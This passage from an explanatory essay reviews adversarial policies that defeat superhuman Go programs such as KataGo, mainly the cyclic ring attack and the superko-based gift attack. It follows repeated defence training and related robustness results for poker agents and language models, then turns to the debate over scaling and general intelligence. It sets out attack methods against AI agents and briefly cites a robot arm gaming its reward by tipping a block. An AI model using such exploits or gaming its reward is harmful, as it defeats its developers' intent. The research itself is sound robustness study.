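| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
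| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

By the formula above, KataGo's exploitability at 4,096 visits is at least 0.946 out of a maximum of 1. The figure for ten million visits is less precise because it is based on 50 games, which gives a margin of error of more than ten percentage points either way. A search of ten million visits takes over an hour per move on a powerful home computer. ELF OpenGo used 80,000 visits per move to beat the professionals.

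The adversary's training used about 14% as much computation as KataGo's. An earlier version, trained with 7.6% as much, won 94% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. Most of the computation went into running KataGo's searches. The adversary played about a million games, less than 2% of KataGo's total, and a single evaluation by KataGo's network takes nearly 50 times as much computation as one by the adversary's smaller network.

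### Why KataGo misjudges a ring

Wu suggested that KataGo's network may count a ring's liberties more than once and so greatly overestimate the ring's safety. Each layer of the network mainly combines information from nearby points, so information about a group's liberties has to travel along the group from stone to stone. In a ring, that information can travel all the way round and return to where it started, and the network may have no way to detect that it has already counted those liberties.

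Wang and colleagues compared pairs of positions that differ only in the colour of one stone, which completes the ring in one position and leaves a gap in the other. The change doesn't affect which groups are safe or what the best move is, yet many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently. The ring itself therefore causes the error. The explanation that the network counts liberties twice is still a hypothesis.

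Rings of this kind are rare in normal games, so self-play gave KataGo little practice with them. The team's Go expert looked at games from different stages of the adversary's training and found no consistent plan early on. The adversary later attacked large groups of any shape that were short of liberties, which worked only against KataGo without search. It settled on rings about halfway through training, and learned only towards the end to beat KataGo when KataGo searched with thousands of visits.

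More search helps KataGo. In ten positions where it had made a losing move at 1,600 visits, it found a winning move in eight when given 500,000 visits. But the search relies on the same network to choose which moves to examine and to evaluate the resulting positions. If the network rates the ring as safe, the search spends few visits on moves that defend it and may not look far enough ahead to reach the capture.

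Training against stronger searches also made the adversary's traps deeper. In a sample of games it won against a KataGo using ten million visits, KataGo's last chance to save the game came an average of 8.4 moves before the capture, compared with 6.4 in games that an earlier adversary won against a much weaker search. When the researchers gave KataGo a billion visits for each of five positions from games it had lost at a million visits, it still chose a losing move every time.

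### Beginners beat the adversary

One of the researchers, a novice at Go, played the adversary twice and won by 36.5 and 65.5 points. The team then put it on KGS, an online Go server, where the public played more than 2,300 games against it in a month. Its rank settled at about 17 kyu, which is the level of a novice. The results form a loop:

amateurs beat the adversary → the adversary beats KataGo → KataGo beats professionals → professionals beat amateurs

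The adversary's search was still predicting KataGo's moves when it played against people, which might have weakened its play. The researchers doubted that a better model of its human opponents would have helped much, since the adversary struggled even against some other versions of KataGo. The fully trained adversary did poorly against a very early version that is far weaker than the final one. Their expert guessed that the early version plays many unnecessary defensive moves, as human beginners do, and that some of these happen to save the ring.

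The loop is strong evidence against the hope that Go becomes transitive at the highest levels of play. KataGo can beat professionals, yet it lost to an opponent that most amateurs can beat.

### The attack against other programs, and by people

Wang and colleagues also tested the adversary, without training it further, against two other programs. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but the best human players almost never beat either program, and the adversary was still predicting KataGo's moves rather than its opponent's. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, shows two of the wins against Leela Zero, by 354.5 and 367.5 points. White received 6.5 points for moving second, so the adversary must have owned all 361 intersections at the end of both games. The researchers had turned off resignation, so Leela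 Zero had to play on after it lost the ring.

People were much better than the adversary at transferring the attack to other programs. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then played without computer help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on KGS, a version of KataGo run by someone outside the team. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits per move.

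Pelrine then played the KGS program in handicap games, in which the weaker player begins with extra stones on the board. He gave the program three, five and nine stones and still won. According to Wang and colleagues, a professional who received nine stones would win practically every game against any opponent, human or machine.

He follows the same steps as the adversary. He places a group for the program to surround, then surrounds the program's ring of stones and secures the capture before the program defends. He also has to hold enough of the board elsewhere for the capture to decide the game. Other players have since used the attack against several more programs, including ELF OpenGo and FineArt.

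Pelrine is a strong player, so his wins do not show that a beginner could do the same. They do show that the weakness is general and that a person can understand it, rather than a fixed sequence of moves that confuses one network. They also illustrate the difference in sample efficiency between people and agents. The adversary needed about a million games to develop the attack, while Pelrine learned it from game records, though he did not have to discover it. People had played against KataGo and used it for analysis since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, none had found a reliable way to exploit the weakness.

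### An independent attack on AlphaZero

Timbers, Bard and colleagues (2022) independently developed a similar attack in *Approximate Exploitability*. Their program also trains against a frozen opponent and uses that opponent's network to predict its moves. They tested it on two agents they had trained with AlphaZero's method, one that followed the original recipe and one that learned to estimate its chances of winning in a different way.

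The modified agent won about 77% of its games against the original, but it was easier to exploit. When both the modified and original agents used 800 visits per move, the attacker won roughly 40% of its games against the modified agent and 20% against the original. A developer who chose between the two agents by their games against each other would therefore have picked the more exploitable one.

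The attack became much stronger when Timbers and colleagues gradually increased the victim's search from 1 visit to 800. They report win rates of around 90% with this curriculum, but Wang and colleagues read the same results as 90% against the agent without search and 65% at 800 visits. Wang and colleagues also estimated the agent's strength at 800 visits as anywhere from the top 300 human players to slightly superhuman. The agent is not public, so outsiders could not settle the question with a match. The KataGo result is therefore the clearer case of a superhuman victim, but the AlphaZero result makes it unlikely that something peculiar to KataGo's training causes the problem.

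Wang and colleagues acknowledged that Go programs might be unusually vulnerable, but there is some evidence of similar weaknesses in other games. Timbers and colleagues also attacked a reproduction of Slumbot, a strong program for two-player no-limit poker, and won about 1.26 big blinds per hand (a big blind is the larger of the two compulsory bets). The reproduction would have lost only 0.75 big blinds per hand by folding every time. Samvelyan (2024), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, searched a football video game for situations that a leading trained agent handles badly, with the ball in 160 different areas of the pitch. The search found varied failures, including some involving the offside rule.

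### What "superhuman" measures

Go players compare their strength with Elo ratings, which give each player a single number. If one player's rating is d points higher, the predicted chance that this player wins is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

A single rating can't describe the adversary, because its results depend almost entirely on whom it plays. Wang and colleagues estimated KataGo's rating at 4,500 with 512 visits per move, when the top human was rated 3,845. KataGo is even stronger with 4,096 visits, and the adversary wins 97.3% of its games against it at that setting. This win rate implies a rating about 620 points above KataGo's, or more than 5,100. A player with that rating would be expected to beat the best human in more than 999 games out of 1,000, but the adversary loses to novices.

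The estimate of 4,500 is also weak because hardly any of it comes from games between KataGo and people. The researchers started from ELF OpenGo's wins over professionals and followed a chain of matches between programs, assuming at each step that strength against one opponent carries over to another. KataGo's advantage over people is so large that the conclusion is probably right for ordinary games, but the same reasoning would have given the wrong answer about the adversary's strength.

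People may be exploitable too, as a defender of the label "superhuman" can point out. No program has practised for a million games against a professional who couldn't learn between games, and one that did might find weaknesses that let it win every time, so the comparison between KataGo and people is incomplete. Still, a person would have recognised the danger in the losing positions that the expert examined. A professional who lost a ring of stones once would also watch for it in the next game, whereas the frozen KataGo lost to the same plan hundreds of times.

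KataGo's results are superhuman against people who try to win by playing good Go, but they are a poor guide to how it will do against an opponent who looks for its mistakes. Pelrine played that way and won even after giving KataGo nine handicap stones.

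## Can the weaknesses be trained away?

If self-play rarely produces rings, an obvious remedy is to add them to the training games. David Wu began doing this in December 2022, starting 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from hand-written positions based on the cyclic attack. He later added positions that online players had found, and the share grew to a few tenths of a percent.

This largely stopped the original adversary. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, when playing without search, the KataGo network released in May 2023 won 1,882 of 2,000 games against it, whereas the 2022 network had lost every game. Wang and colleagues then continued training the adversary against the new network, and the adversary won 47% of its games at 4,096 visits.

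Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested whether more training of this kind, or a different defence, would protect Go programs against attack. Four of the five researchers had worked on the original attack. They considered Go a favourable case for the defender because the programs play far better than people on average, an opponent can only make legal moves, and the weakness to fix first was already known.

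They tried three defences and used the same method as before to train new adversaries against each. The table shows how the new adversaries did. Its last column compares the computation used to train each adversary, including any earlier adversary it started from, with that used to train the program it attacked.

| Program attacked | Adversary | Program's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Relative compute |
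|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic, larger ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic, larger ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of defence | Ninth adversary in the series | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
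| KataGo after nine rounds of defence | Ninth adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of defence | Fresh adversary | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Original adversary, retrained | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

### Training on set positions

The December 2023 version of KataGo had trained on Wu's positions for a year. The researchers trained one new adversary starting from the one that had attacked the May 2023 network, and it learned another cyclic attack. They started a second from an early stage of the original adversary's training, before it had settled on cyclic attacks, hoping it would find a different kind of attack.

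The adversary found the "gift attack". It depends on the superko rule, which forbids a move that recreates an earlier position of the whole board. KataGo plays a stone that lets the adversary capture two stones. KataGo then needs to capture one stone in return, but superko forbids this because it would repeat an earlier position. The adversary sets up the exchange so that one of its own dead groups comes back to life.

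KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network receives an input marking the moves the rule forbids. Tseng and colleagues point out that the gift would not have helped KataGo even without the rule. Wu found that older networks misjudged the same positions, so his training on rings had probably not caused the weakness.

In February 2024 Wu added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training. By May the gift attack won none of 200 games at 512 visits, and the cyclic attack's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%. The researchers then trained another adversary, which builds a larger, oblong ring, and it beat the May 2024 network in most games even at 65,536 visits. The new adversary's training started from the 2023 adversary and took 293 further GPU-days, about 0.7% of the computation used to train KataGo.

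### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Wu could only write positions for attacks that somebody had already found. Tseng and colleagues automated the cycle, starting from the 2022 version of KataGo and the original adversary. In each round they trained KataGo against a frozen copy of the latest adversary. These games made up 18% of the total, and the rest were ordinary self-play, meant to preserve KataGo's general skill. They then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo.

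With at least 16 visits per move, each version of KataGo usually beat the adversary it had trained against and all the earlier ones, but it rarely won every game. The ninth version won about 97% of its training games against an adversary whose strategy the researchers describe as weak and degenerate. The defence also made KataGo somewhat weaker in ordinary play, since the undefended 2022 version won 66% of its games against the ninth version when both used 4,096 visits.

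The ninth adversary then beat the ninth version of KataGo in 42% of games at 65,536 visits, although it had never practised against more than 512. All nine adversaries used rings, but they differed in the size and position of the ring and especially in the group inside it, which some kept small and others made very large. The researchers judged that a person who knew how to beat one of these attacks would almost certainly know how to beat all of them.

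A real attacker would not necessarily continue from the adversaries that KataGo had trained against, so the researchers trained a new adversary from the same early stage that had led to the gift attack. It found another cyclic attack and won 81% of its games at 512 visits, using just under 5% as much computation as the defended KataGo. This percentage slightly overstates the attacker's advantage, because the defended KataGo's total includes the computation used to train the adversaries it practised against. At 4,096 visits the new adversary won only 4% of games, and further training had stopped helping. A second new adversary won 91% at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096.

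### A different kind of network

KataGo and the other Go programs known to have the weakness probably all used convolutional networks, whose layers combine information from neighbouring points. Wu's hypothesis about double-counted liberties relied on this local processing. Each layer of a vision transformer can compare distant parts of the board directly, so the network might be able to process the ring as a whole.

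Tseng and colleagues trained a vision transformer from scratch by self-play. It is much weaker than KataGo with the same amount of search, but they estimated that it played at the level of the best human players at 32,768 visits. It won two of three games against professionals, and *Adversarial policies in Go* calls it "just shy of superhuman" at that number of visits.

Before any training against the transformer, the original adversary won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. After further training against the transformer, it won 78% at 65,536 visits. The transformer misjudged rings even on boards as small as 11 by 11. In total, the adversary used more than four times as much computation as the transformer, and the further training alone took about 70% of the transformer's total.

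The experiment therefore shows that convolutional networks are not the only cause of this weakness. The type of network may still matter, and the researchers allow that a much deeper transformer or some other design might solve the problem.

Some evidence suggests that network design helps. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2025), Ju, Wu and colleagues built a network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers. In a test based on 24 of the original adversary's games, the attack succeeded 23.91% of the time against this network and 70.44% of the time against a purely convolutional one. However, those games came from an adversary trained to beat KataGo. Every defence that Tseng and colleagues tested also did well against old attacks, and failed only when they trained a new adversary against it.

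### Why does the weakness keep coming back?

Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. It gives a program little incentive to explore, because the opponent always has the same strength and chooses moves in the same way. The program may therefore settle on a method of judging groups that works in the games it plays but fails badly on rings. The transformer experiment is consistent with this explanation, because it changed the network but kept self-play. The researchers acknowledge that the result is equally consistent with a general limitation of deep learning.

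Ju and colleagues tested networks trained on a million games between strong human players, and the convolutional network still misjudged rings. This suggests that self-play cannot be the whole explanation. Human games also contain few rings, so the problem may be that examples are rare in both kinds of game.

The rarity of rings explains how the weakness arose, but it explains less convincingly why the weakness survived nine rounds in which almost a fifth of KataGo's games were against an opponent that used them. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the networks fail to represent cyclic groups as a general feature, which amateurs learn easily. KataGo seems instead to have learned how to handle particular kinds of ring, which would explain why each version could beat all the earlier adversaries but not the next one.

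The two explanations are compatible, and the network might learn the general idea from a wider range of examples. Nine adversaries that each keep repeating one shape provide much less variety than one would expect from the number of games. In Procgen, agents sometimes needed 10,000 different training levels before they played new levels as well as those. Researchers could test this idea for Go by training KataGo on hundreds of different attacks and then checking whether a new adversary could still beat it with a ring.

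The gift attack needs a separate explanation because it involves no ring. In the Alignment Forum discussion of *Beyond the Board*, a summary of this research, a commenter suggested that the gift attack and the first of the two new attacks exploit the network's limited horizon. The adversary would delay the damage by enough moves that the network fails to detect it. This explanation fits the slow construction of a ring better than the gift attack, where the damage comes within a few moves.

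### How much harder did attacks become?

The defences made KataGo harder to beat. The original adversary kept winning against the undefended version even at ten million visits, while both new adversaries won almost no games at 4,096 visits against the version with nine rounds of training. Successful attacks also became more specialised. The cyclic adversary that beat the December 2023 network formed almost the same shape inside the ring every time, which suggests that fewer kinds of ring still worked.

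Defending against a known attack also took much less compute than finding a new one. Over the nine rounds, training KataGo took 282 GPU-days and training the adversaries took 5,114, about 18 times as much. In the fourth round, KataGo needed 8 GPU-days to learn its defence, and the adversary then needed 1,195 to find its next attack.

Tseng and colleagues conclude that the balance favours the attacker, although those figures seem to favour the defender. A defender can train only against attacks that already exist. An attacker can then study the finished program and needs just one new attack that works. That defence takes few resources would matter much more if a developer could respond to every attack as soon as it appeared.

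It is also hard to tell when a program has become safe. The original adversary made little progress for several hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked against deep searches. An adversary that has stopped improving might therefore be stuck for good or about to make a similar jump. The two fresh adversaries had low win rates against the defended KataGo at 4,096 visits, but the ninth adversary in the series showed that KataGo was not secure at that setting.

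Tseng and colleagues suggest finding attacks faster, so that developers can train against many more of them. They also suggest kinds of training that might discover attacks without a separate attacker, for example by keeping a varied population of opponents, as AlphaStar's league did. Samvelyan developed one such method, MAESTRO, which chooses the opponent and the environment together, looking for pairs in which the agent falls furthest short of what it could have achieved. He tested it on a laser-tag game and a car-racing game, both much easier to learn than professional Go.

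### Would a person survive the same treatment?

Defenders of the programs can still object that a professional who couldn't learn between games might lose to such an attacker too. Nobody can test this, so the objection is hard to refute.

Tseng and colleagues use a standard that partly avoids it. They call a program "human-robust" if an all-knowing observer could never expect a much better result from handing one of the program's decisions to a person of ordinary skill. The person does not know the opponent's plan in advance and has to find the better move consistently and on purpose. That last condition excludes beginners who save a ring by accident because they like capturing stones that are already dead.

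Under this definition, a program fails if it loses through mistakes that people would not make, even if a frozen professional would also lose. None of the defended programs passed. The researchers report that an amateur can almost always defend against these attacks, usually by capturing the small group inside the ring in time. A human expert also managed to carry out several of the attacks on the defended programs.

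The objection is stronger against the win rates, because a person learns during a match and the tests did not let KataGo do so. Tseng and colleagues mention defences that update a program while an attacker is still learning to exploit it, but they did not test any. Wu did a slow version of this when he added positions to KataGo's training, and it worked against each attack he had seen. A network that updated after every loss might do considerably better than the frozen ones, but it would still have to learn something more general than the shape of the ring that last beat it.

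### KataGo in 2026

KataGo has changed a lot since these tests. On 29 July 2026, its developers announced on the KataGo training website the first official release to support transformer networks, and on 25 August they added the first of these networks to the main training run. They describe the transformers as stronger and more efficient than all earlier networks, and a transformer now has the highest rating of any network in the run. In September they reported that training problems were probably still holding the transformers back.

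Nobody appears to have published an attack on these networks, or a test of how they judge rings, but that isn't evidence that the weakness has gone. The earlier vision transformer had it too, and each previous version of KataGo looked secure until somebody trained an adversary against it. But the transformer's failure doesn't show that the new networks would also fail, because they are far stronger and come from a training run that has included cyclic positions for years.

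KataGo is clearly strong in ordinary play. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) describes an official match that year in which Shin Jinseo, the strongest professional in the world, started with two extra stones and had more time than KataGo. He had these advantages because people can no longer compete with the best programs on even terms.

### Is the problem peculiar to Go?

Attacks on simulated robots, a poker program and a football agent suggested that the weakness is not limited to Go. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studied settings with more than two parties and tested existing defences. A defence designed against attackers who tamper with the environment had no effect on adversarial policies. This supports the lesson from Go that a defence against one kind of attack may do nothing against another.

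In *When Actions Disappear*, Kujur (2026) studied attackers that remove some of a self-play-trained agent's legal actions before it chooses, rather than attackers that play oddly. At least one legal action always remains. A broken motor or a withdrawn software function could similarly limit a real system. Kujur trained a second network to decide which actions to remove and compared it with random removal.

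Most of the tests used simplified versions of poker. In the largest, where the agent could face 5,531 different situations, it lost an average of 0.09 per hand with all its actions available, 0.63 when actions were removed at random, and 3.00 when the network chose which to remove. The number of situations affected does not fully explain the difference. When Kujur matched that number at about 65 in the standard version of the game, the agent still lost more than twice as much with the network's removals as with random ones.

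The pattern also appeared in a small grid game, where the agent must reach a goal before a predator intercepts it. Its average reward fell from 0.70 to 0.04 with random removals and to −0.58 with chosen ones. When the agent could never move up, it found another route and did as well as before. In a second grid game, where the agent collects resources, chosen removals did only slightly more harm than random ones.

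These results show that an attacker can do great damage by removing the right options, but they are weak evidence about the kind of failure seen in KataGo. KataGo had a winning move available and did not play it, whereas Kujur's agents may have had no good move left, in which case a perfect player would have lost too. This probably explains why they did not recover when they continued training with those actions still unavailable. The agents were also small learners in small games, so the study cannot show whether superhuman agents would be affected as much. The football and poker results are better evidence that the problem extends beyond Go.

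### Does robustness grow with scale?

The Go experiments provide little evidence on whether larger size alone would remove these weaknesses, because KataGo's later networks differ from the earlier ones in design and training as well as size. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of size more directly in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, using language models with 7.6 million to about 14 billion parameters.

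In most of the tasks, a model sorted text into two classes, such as spam and ordinary email. An attacker then altered texts that the model had classified correctly, without changing the right answer. The attack success rate is the share of these altered texts that the model got wrong, so it excludes texts that the model already misclassified without an attack.

Increasing size alone did not reliably make models harder to fool. On film reviews, the attacks' success rate fell from almost 100% against the smallest model in one family to under 20% against the largest. On spam, a model more than 50 times larger than another was easier to fool. On a task that compared the lengths of two words, size made no visible difference.

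Training on attacked examples helped much more. On several tasks, five rounds reduced the attacks' success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it under 5% for models of every size. Larger models reached a given level of robustness with fewer examples but more total computation, because they use more computation per example.

Howe and colleagues then compared the two sides' spending. Suppose that a defender spends computation D on this training, and that an attacker needs computation A to succeed on 2% of texts. For a model of fixed size, they found roughly

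A ∝ Dˢ, with s below 1.

If s were 0.5, doubling D would force the attacker to spend only about 1.4 times as much. The attacker gains when both sides double their spending, and this held for every model size studied.

However, attackers needed more compute against larger models, even when the compute used for defence stayed the same. If that trend continued, attacking a large enough model would eventually take more compute than defending it. This prediction extrapolates from modest models, one method of defence and mostly simple tasks, and a better method of attack could change it.

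Size also affected how well a defence worked against attacks the model had not seen in training. When Howe and colleagues changed the attack slightly, large models kept most of their robustness, while small ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. Models of every size lacked reliable protection against larger changes. A much larger Go network might likewise learn to recognise a new kind of ring from the ones it had trained on, but still lose to something as different as the gift attack.

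## What did critics and defenders of scaling conclude?

Critics and defenders of scaling mostly accepted the same facts about the game-playing agents but drew opposite conclusions, partly because they used the word "general" for two different things. A general method, such as AlphaZero's, can learn many tasks one at a time, while a general agent is a single trained system that can handle many tasks, including some it was not trained on.

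In June 2018, after OpenAI Five had begun to beat semi-professionals, OpenAI's co-founder Sam Altman moved from one sense to the other within a few lines of *Reinforcement Learning Progress*. He first said that deep reinforcement learning can solve extremely hard problems, given enough computing power and a really good simulation of the problem. That describes a method and is close to the middle claim. He then called the work "an important step on the road towards general intelligence". The only link he offered was that it is easy to imagine using the approach in environments that look increasingly like the real world.

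Doubts about whether the method would work across games have mostly turned out wrong. After AlphaGo mastered Go, Langford wrote in *Alphago Is Not the Solution to AI* that it was unclear whether the algorithm would extend to board games where Monte Carlo tree search works less well. AlphaZero then mastered chess and shogi. When OpenAI Five appeared, Irpan was most surprised that plain PPO could handle such a long time horizon. The critics had better arguments for doubting that a general method would lead to a general agent.

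### Why games suit the method

Four months before OpenAI Five's first results, Irpan (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*, called reinforcement learning "an incredibly general paradigm" whose policies can be "surprisingly narrow in scope". He listed its successes and looked for features they shared. Developers could usually generate almost unlimited experience, and they had often simplified the problem. In competitive games, one agent could play both sides. The reward was clear and hard to cheat, or at least arrived quickly and often. Irpan did not think any of these conditions was strictly necessary, but each made learning easier, and in most real-world problems developers cannot generate experience so easily.

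He argues that successes under such favourable conditions are weak evidence about problems that lack them. This follows if the agents succeeded because of those conditions, and his examples of failure suggest that they did. In one experiment, researchers wanted a robot arm to pick up a block, so they rewarded it for raising the block's underside. The arm learned to tip the block over. A Go program has no such loophole, because it is rewarded for winning, which is exactly what its developers want.

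Training was also unreliable. Irpan ran the same program ten times on the simple task of balancing a pendulum, changing only the random numbers it started from, and three of the runs failed. He quoted Andrej Karpathy, then a researcher at OpenAI, who had written that supervised learning (learning from examples with known answers) "wants to work", while reinforcement learning "must be forced to work". Failed runs are harder to repeat on a physical robot than in a fast simulator.

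None of this counts against the weak claim. It doesn't count against the middle claim either, because Berner and colleagues had already limited their hypothesis to environments that can run in hundreds of thousands of copies. It does count against the strong claim, which is true only if the method works without those advantages. OpenAI accepted part of the criticism when it called reducing the amount of experience "a next challenge for RL".

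Developers may be able to create some of the missing conditions. In a June 2018 comment on OpenAI Five, the writer Gwern Branwen called its sample efficiency "horrible" but thought that brute force with a simulator could go a long way. He added that "simulators can be learned". If a network learns to predict how the world responds to actions, an agent can practise on those predictions. Irpan had named this as one of the field's hopes, but warned that "Everyone wants to do it, not many people know how."

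Tessler replied to Irpan two years later, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Works*, that researchers had tackled most of the problems Irpan raised. Tessler cited methods that learn from less data or from human preferences, and robust agents that generalise to unseen domains. But handling a problem in one setting does not remove it everywhere. Agents later failed on altered Atari games and KataGo lost to adversaries, which shows that robustness, at least, was still a serious problem.

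### How much did the programmers build in?

DeepMind had presented AlphaGo Zero as learning from a blank slate. Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, disputed this. Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, wrote that

cognition = f(a, r, k, e),

where a stands for built-in algorithms, r for built-in ways of representing information, k for built-in knowledge and e for experience. In a true blank slate, almost everything would come from e. But DeepMind's programmers gave AlphaGo Zero the rules, the structure of the board and Monte Carlo tree search. They chose network layers that recognise a pattern wherever it appears on the board. They also used the fact that a Go position keeps its value when someone rotates or reflects it, and left this out for chess, where it is false.

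Marcus was clearly right that AlphaZero was not a blank slate. He also argued that machinery sufficient for a narrow category of tasks may not be sufficient for others. On his view, AlphaZero's success supports using its methods in two-player, zero-sum games with discrete moves, no chance and no hidden information, but gives weaker support for tasks that differ more from these games. This argument is sound, and it means that success at Go does not directly imply general intelligence.

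He also recommended that researchers build more structure into their systems, including representations of objects, places and causes. He admitted that this part of his case was weaker. It rested partly on a comparison with DeepMind's Atari agent, which had less built-in structure and, he assumed, could not have learned to play Go at the highest level. He suspected that DeepMind had tried this and not reported the failure, but he had no evidence.

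OpenAI Five, which appeared five months later, partly tested Marcus's view. It played Dota 2, a game with hidden information, without tree search, so a program does not need built-in search to play a complex game well. But OpenAI had given it other help, including scripts for buying items, hand-chosen rewards and a list of numbers in place of the screen. Marcus had expected different kinds of task to need different built-in machinery, and this result did not contradict that.

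Sutton gave the opposite advice because computation keeps getting exponentially cheaper. Building in human knowledge may improve results for a while, but over a slightly longer period far more computation becomes available, and methods that can use it perform much better. He also argued that the contents of minds are too complex for researchers to write down. He told them to stop building in ideas about "space, objects, multiple agents, or symmetries" and to build only methods that can discover such things. Marcus's list of things to build in includes objects and locations, so the two directly disagree on this point.

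Marcus and Sutton disagree less about AlphaZero. Marcus counts tree search as built-in structure and treats the program's success as evidence for innateness. Sutton counts search among the general methods that make good use of computation, so both can cite AlphaZero as support. A better test is to remove something specific to a game and see whether performance suffers. DeepMind did this with MuZero, which learned to predict the results of its moves instead of using the rules to look ahead. In the 2020 essay *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern says that MuZero made AlphaZero obsolete and learned tree search implicitly. The second claim is wrong because DeepMind built the search into MuZero. MuZero is good evidence for Sutton's view where the rules are concerned, but it does not show that an agent could learn to search for itself.

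Sutton's argument also does not show that cheaper computation always gives a system more experience to learn from. OpenAI could use cheap computation to get more practice because Dota runs on a computer, but cheaper processors do not give a hospital system more patients to learn from unless someone can simulate them accurately. His historical cases also compare methods with one another, not with humans. They suggest that general methods will beat specialised ones in the long run, but both could still fall short of human generality.

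### Can experience buy skill without intelligence?

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, made the most systematic case against judging progress by games. He reasoned that a system's skill depends on its built-in knowledge and experience as well as its ability to generalise. Developers who can add unlimited knowledge or experience can therefore raise its skill as far as they like without improving that ability, so high skill at a task known in advance does not show that a system is intelligent.

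He illustrated this with a program that stores a table of situations with a good action for each. In a new situation, the program finds the most similar stored one and copies its action. With enough entries, it could play any video game well, but adding entries never improves how it generalises, because the rule for judging similarity stays the same.

Chollet instead defined intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency. A more intelligent system needs less prior knowledge and experience to learn new skills across a given range of tasks, after adjusting for how much those tasks differ from what it has met before. Under this definition, two agents that play equally well can differ greatly in intelligence, and OpenAI Five rates much lower than its play alone would suggest because it used 45,000 years of practice.

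This also answers a common complaint, that critics stop calling a task a test of intelligence as soon as a machine can do it. Chess is a reasonable test for people because nobody is born knowing it, so a person who plays well must have learned it with abilities that are useful for other things. A chess program may have acquired its skill another way, and in that case, Chollet argued, the intelligence belongs to the engineers who made it.

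He called OpenAI Five "very brittle", because within days players who were not champions had found ways to beat it reliably. He also said it had not even generalised to Dota, since it could play only 16 (actually 17) of the more than 100 heroes. Both criticisms have a basis in fact, but the first is one-sided, since very few of the teams in OpenAI's public event won a game.

As an argument about measurement, Chollet's reasoning holds. He also made two stronger claims that need more support.

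One of Chollet's claims was that the neural networks of the time were conceptually similar to his lookup table. AlphaGo Zero's three-day training run covered about 700 million positions (4.9 million games of roughly 150 moves), a tiny share of those possible in Go. A program that copied the move from the most similar position in that run would probably play badly, because a single stone can decide whether a large group lives or dies. The network must have learned something that applies to positions unlike any it had seen. Chollet could call this local generalisation, his term for handling new cases of a familiar task. KataGo's trouble with rings shows that such generalisation can fail even within one game, but it is still much more than looking up a similar case.

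Chollet also claimed that mastering a game with unlimited data "does not bring us any closer" to general AI. This does not follow from his argument about measurement, because a method that produces a narrow agent from one game might produce a broader one from more varied training. He accepted that methods derived from deep learning might one day generalise better, but he wanted researchers to demonstrate this by measuring generalisation instead of winning more matches.

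Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficient learning has critics too. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) treats efficient learning as a sign of intelligence but questions whether it is all that people mean by the word. Chollet proposed testing for intelligence with the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of visual puzzles that the test-taker has not seen before. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that such a test may measure aptitude for one kind of puzzle.

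Chollet's definition also differs from OpenAI's definition of AGI, which concerns how well systems do economically valuable work and not how much practice they need. Systems that became skilled enough by training heavily on each job separately would meet OpenAI's definition but not Chollet's. The definition alone does not show that this approach would fail, so Chollet adds that real tasks keep producing situations nobody planned for, and that collecting enough data to cover them is impractical. His example is a report that 30 million training situations were not enough for a network to learn to drive. This argument returns to Irpan's concern about experience. Unlike the point about measurement, it depends on how much data developers can get and how well their systems generalise from it, and both can change.

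### Variety as the remedy

The defenders' best reply is that inefficiency, narrowness and brittleness result from training that is too small and too uniform. Gwern developed this argument in response to GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI announced in May 2020. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as its predecessor, and was trained only to predict the next piece of text from the internet. But when its prompt contained a few examples, it could do some arithmetic, translate and unscramble anagrams without further training. Gwern calls this meta-learning, or learning to learn.

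His explanation starts with the observation that "neural nets are lazy". Early in training, a network learns whatever shortcuts reduce its errors. It can memorise the answers if the data contains only a few sums, but memorising a vast number would take more of its capacity than a procedure for addition, so training comes to favour the procedure. In the same way, training on thousands of different kinds of problem favours a procedure for working out a new kind from a few examples. A large model trained on varied data should therefore generalise better, learn new tasks from less experience and make fewer strange mistakes.

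This diagnosis fits the Pong agents, which followed the wrong paddle, a shortcut that never failed in training. Chollet could accept it too. Both he and Gwern cite the CoinRun experiments, in which agents coped with new levels after training on thousands of others. Gwern takes the results as evidence that generalisation emerges with more varied training, while Chollet sees only local generalisation, because the developers already had the generator that produced the new levels.

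Gwern and Chollet disagree about what happens as training becomes more varied, from levels of one game to many games and then to much of what people have written. Gwern expects the model to acquire general ways of solving problems. On Chollet's account, developers may only be enlarging the range of familiar tasks. A test on tasks that appear in no training data could distinguish between these possibilities, but such tasks are hard to find when developers train on nearly everything.

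Gwern's argument had a large unknown in it. The scaling trend he used predicts a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, from the computation C used in training:

loss = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

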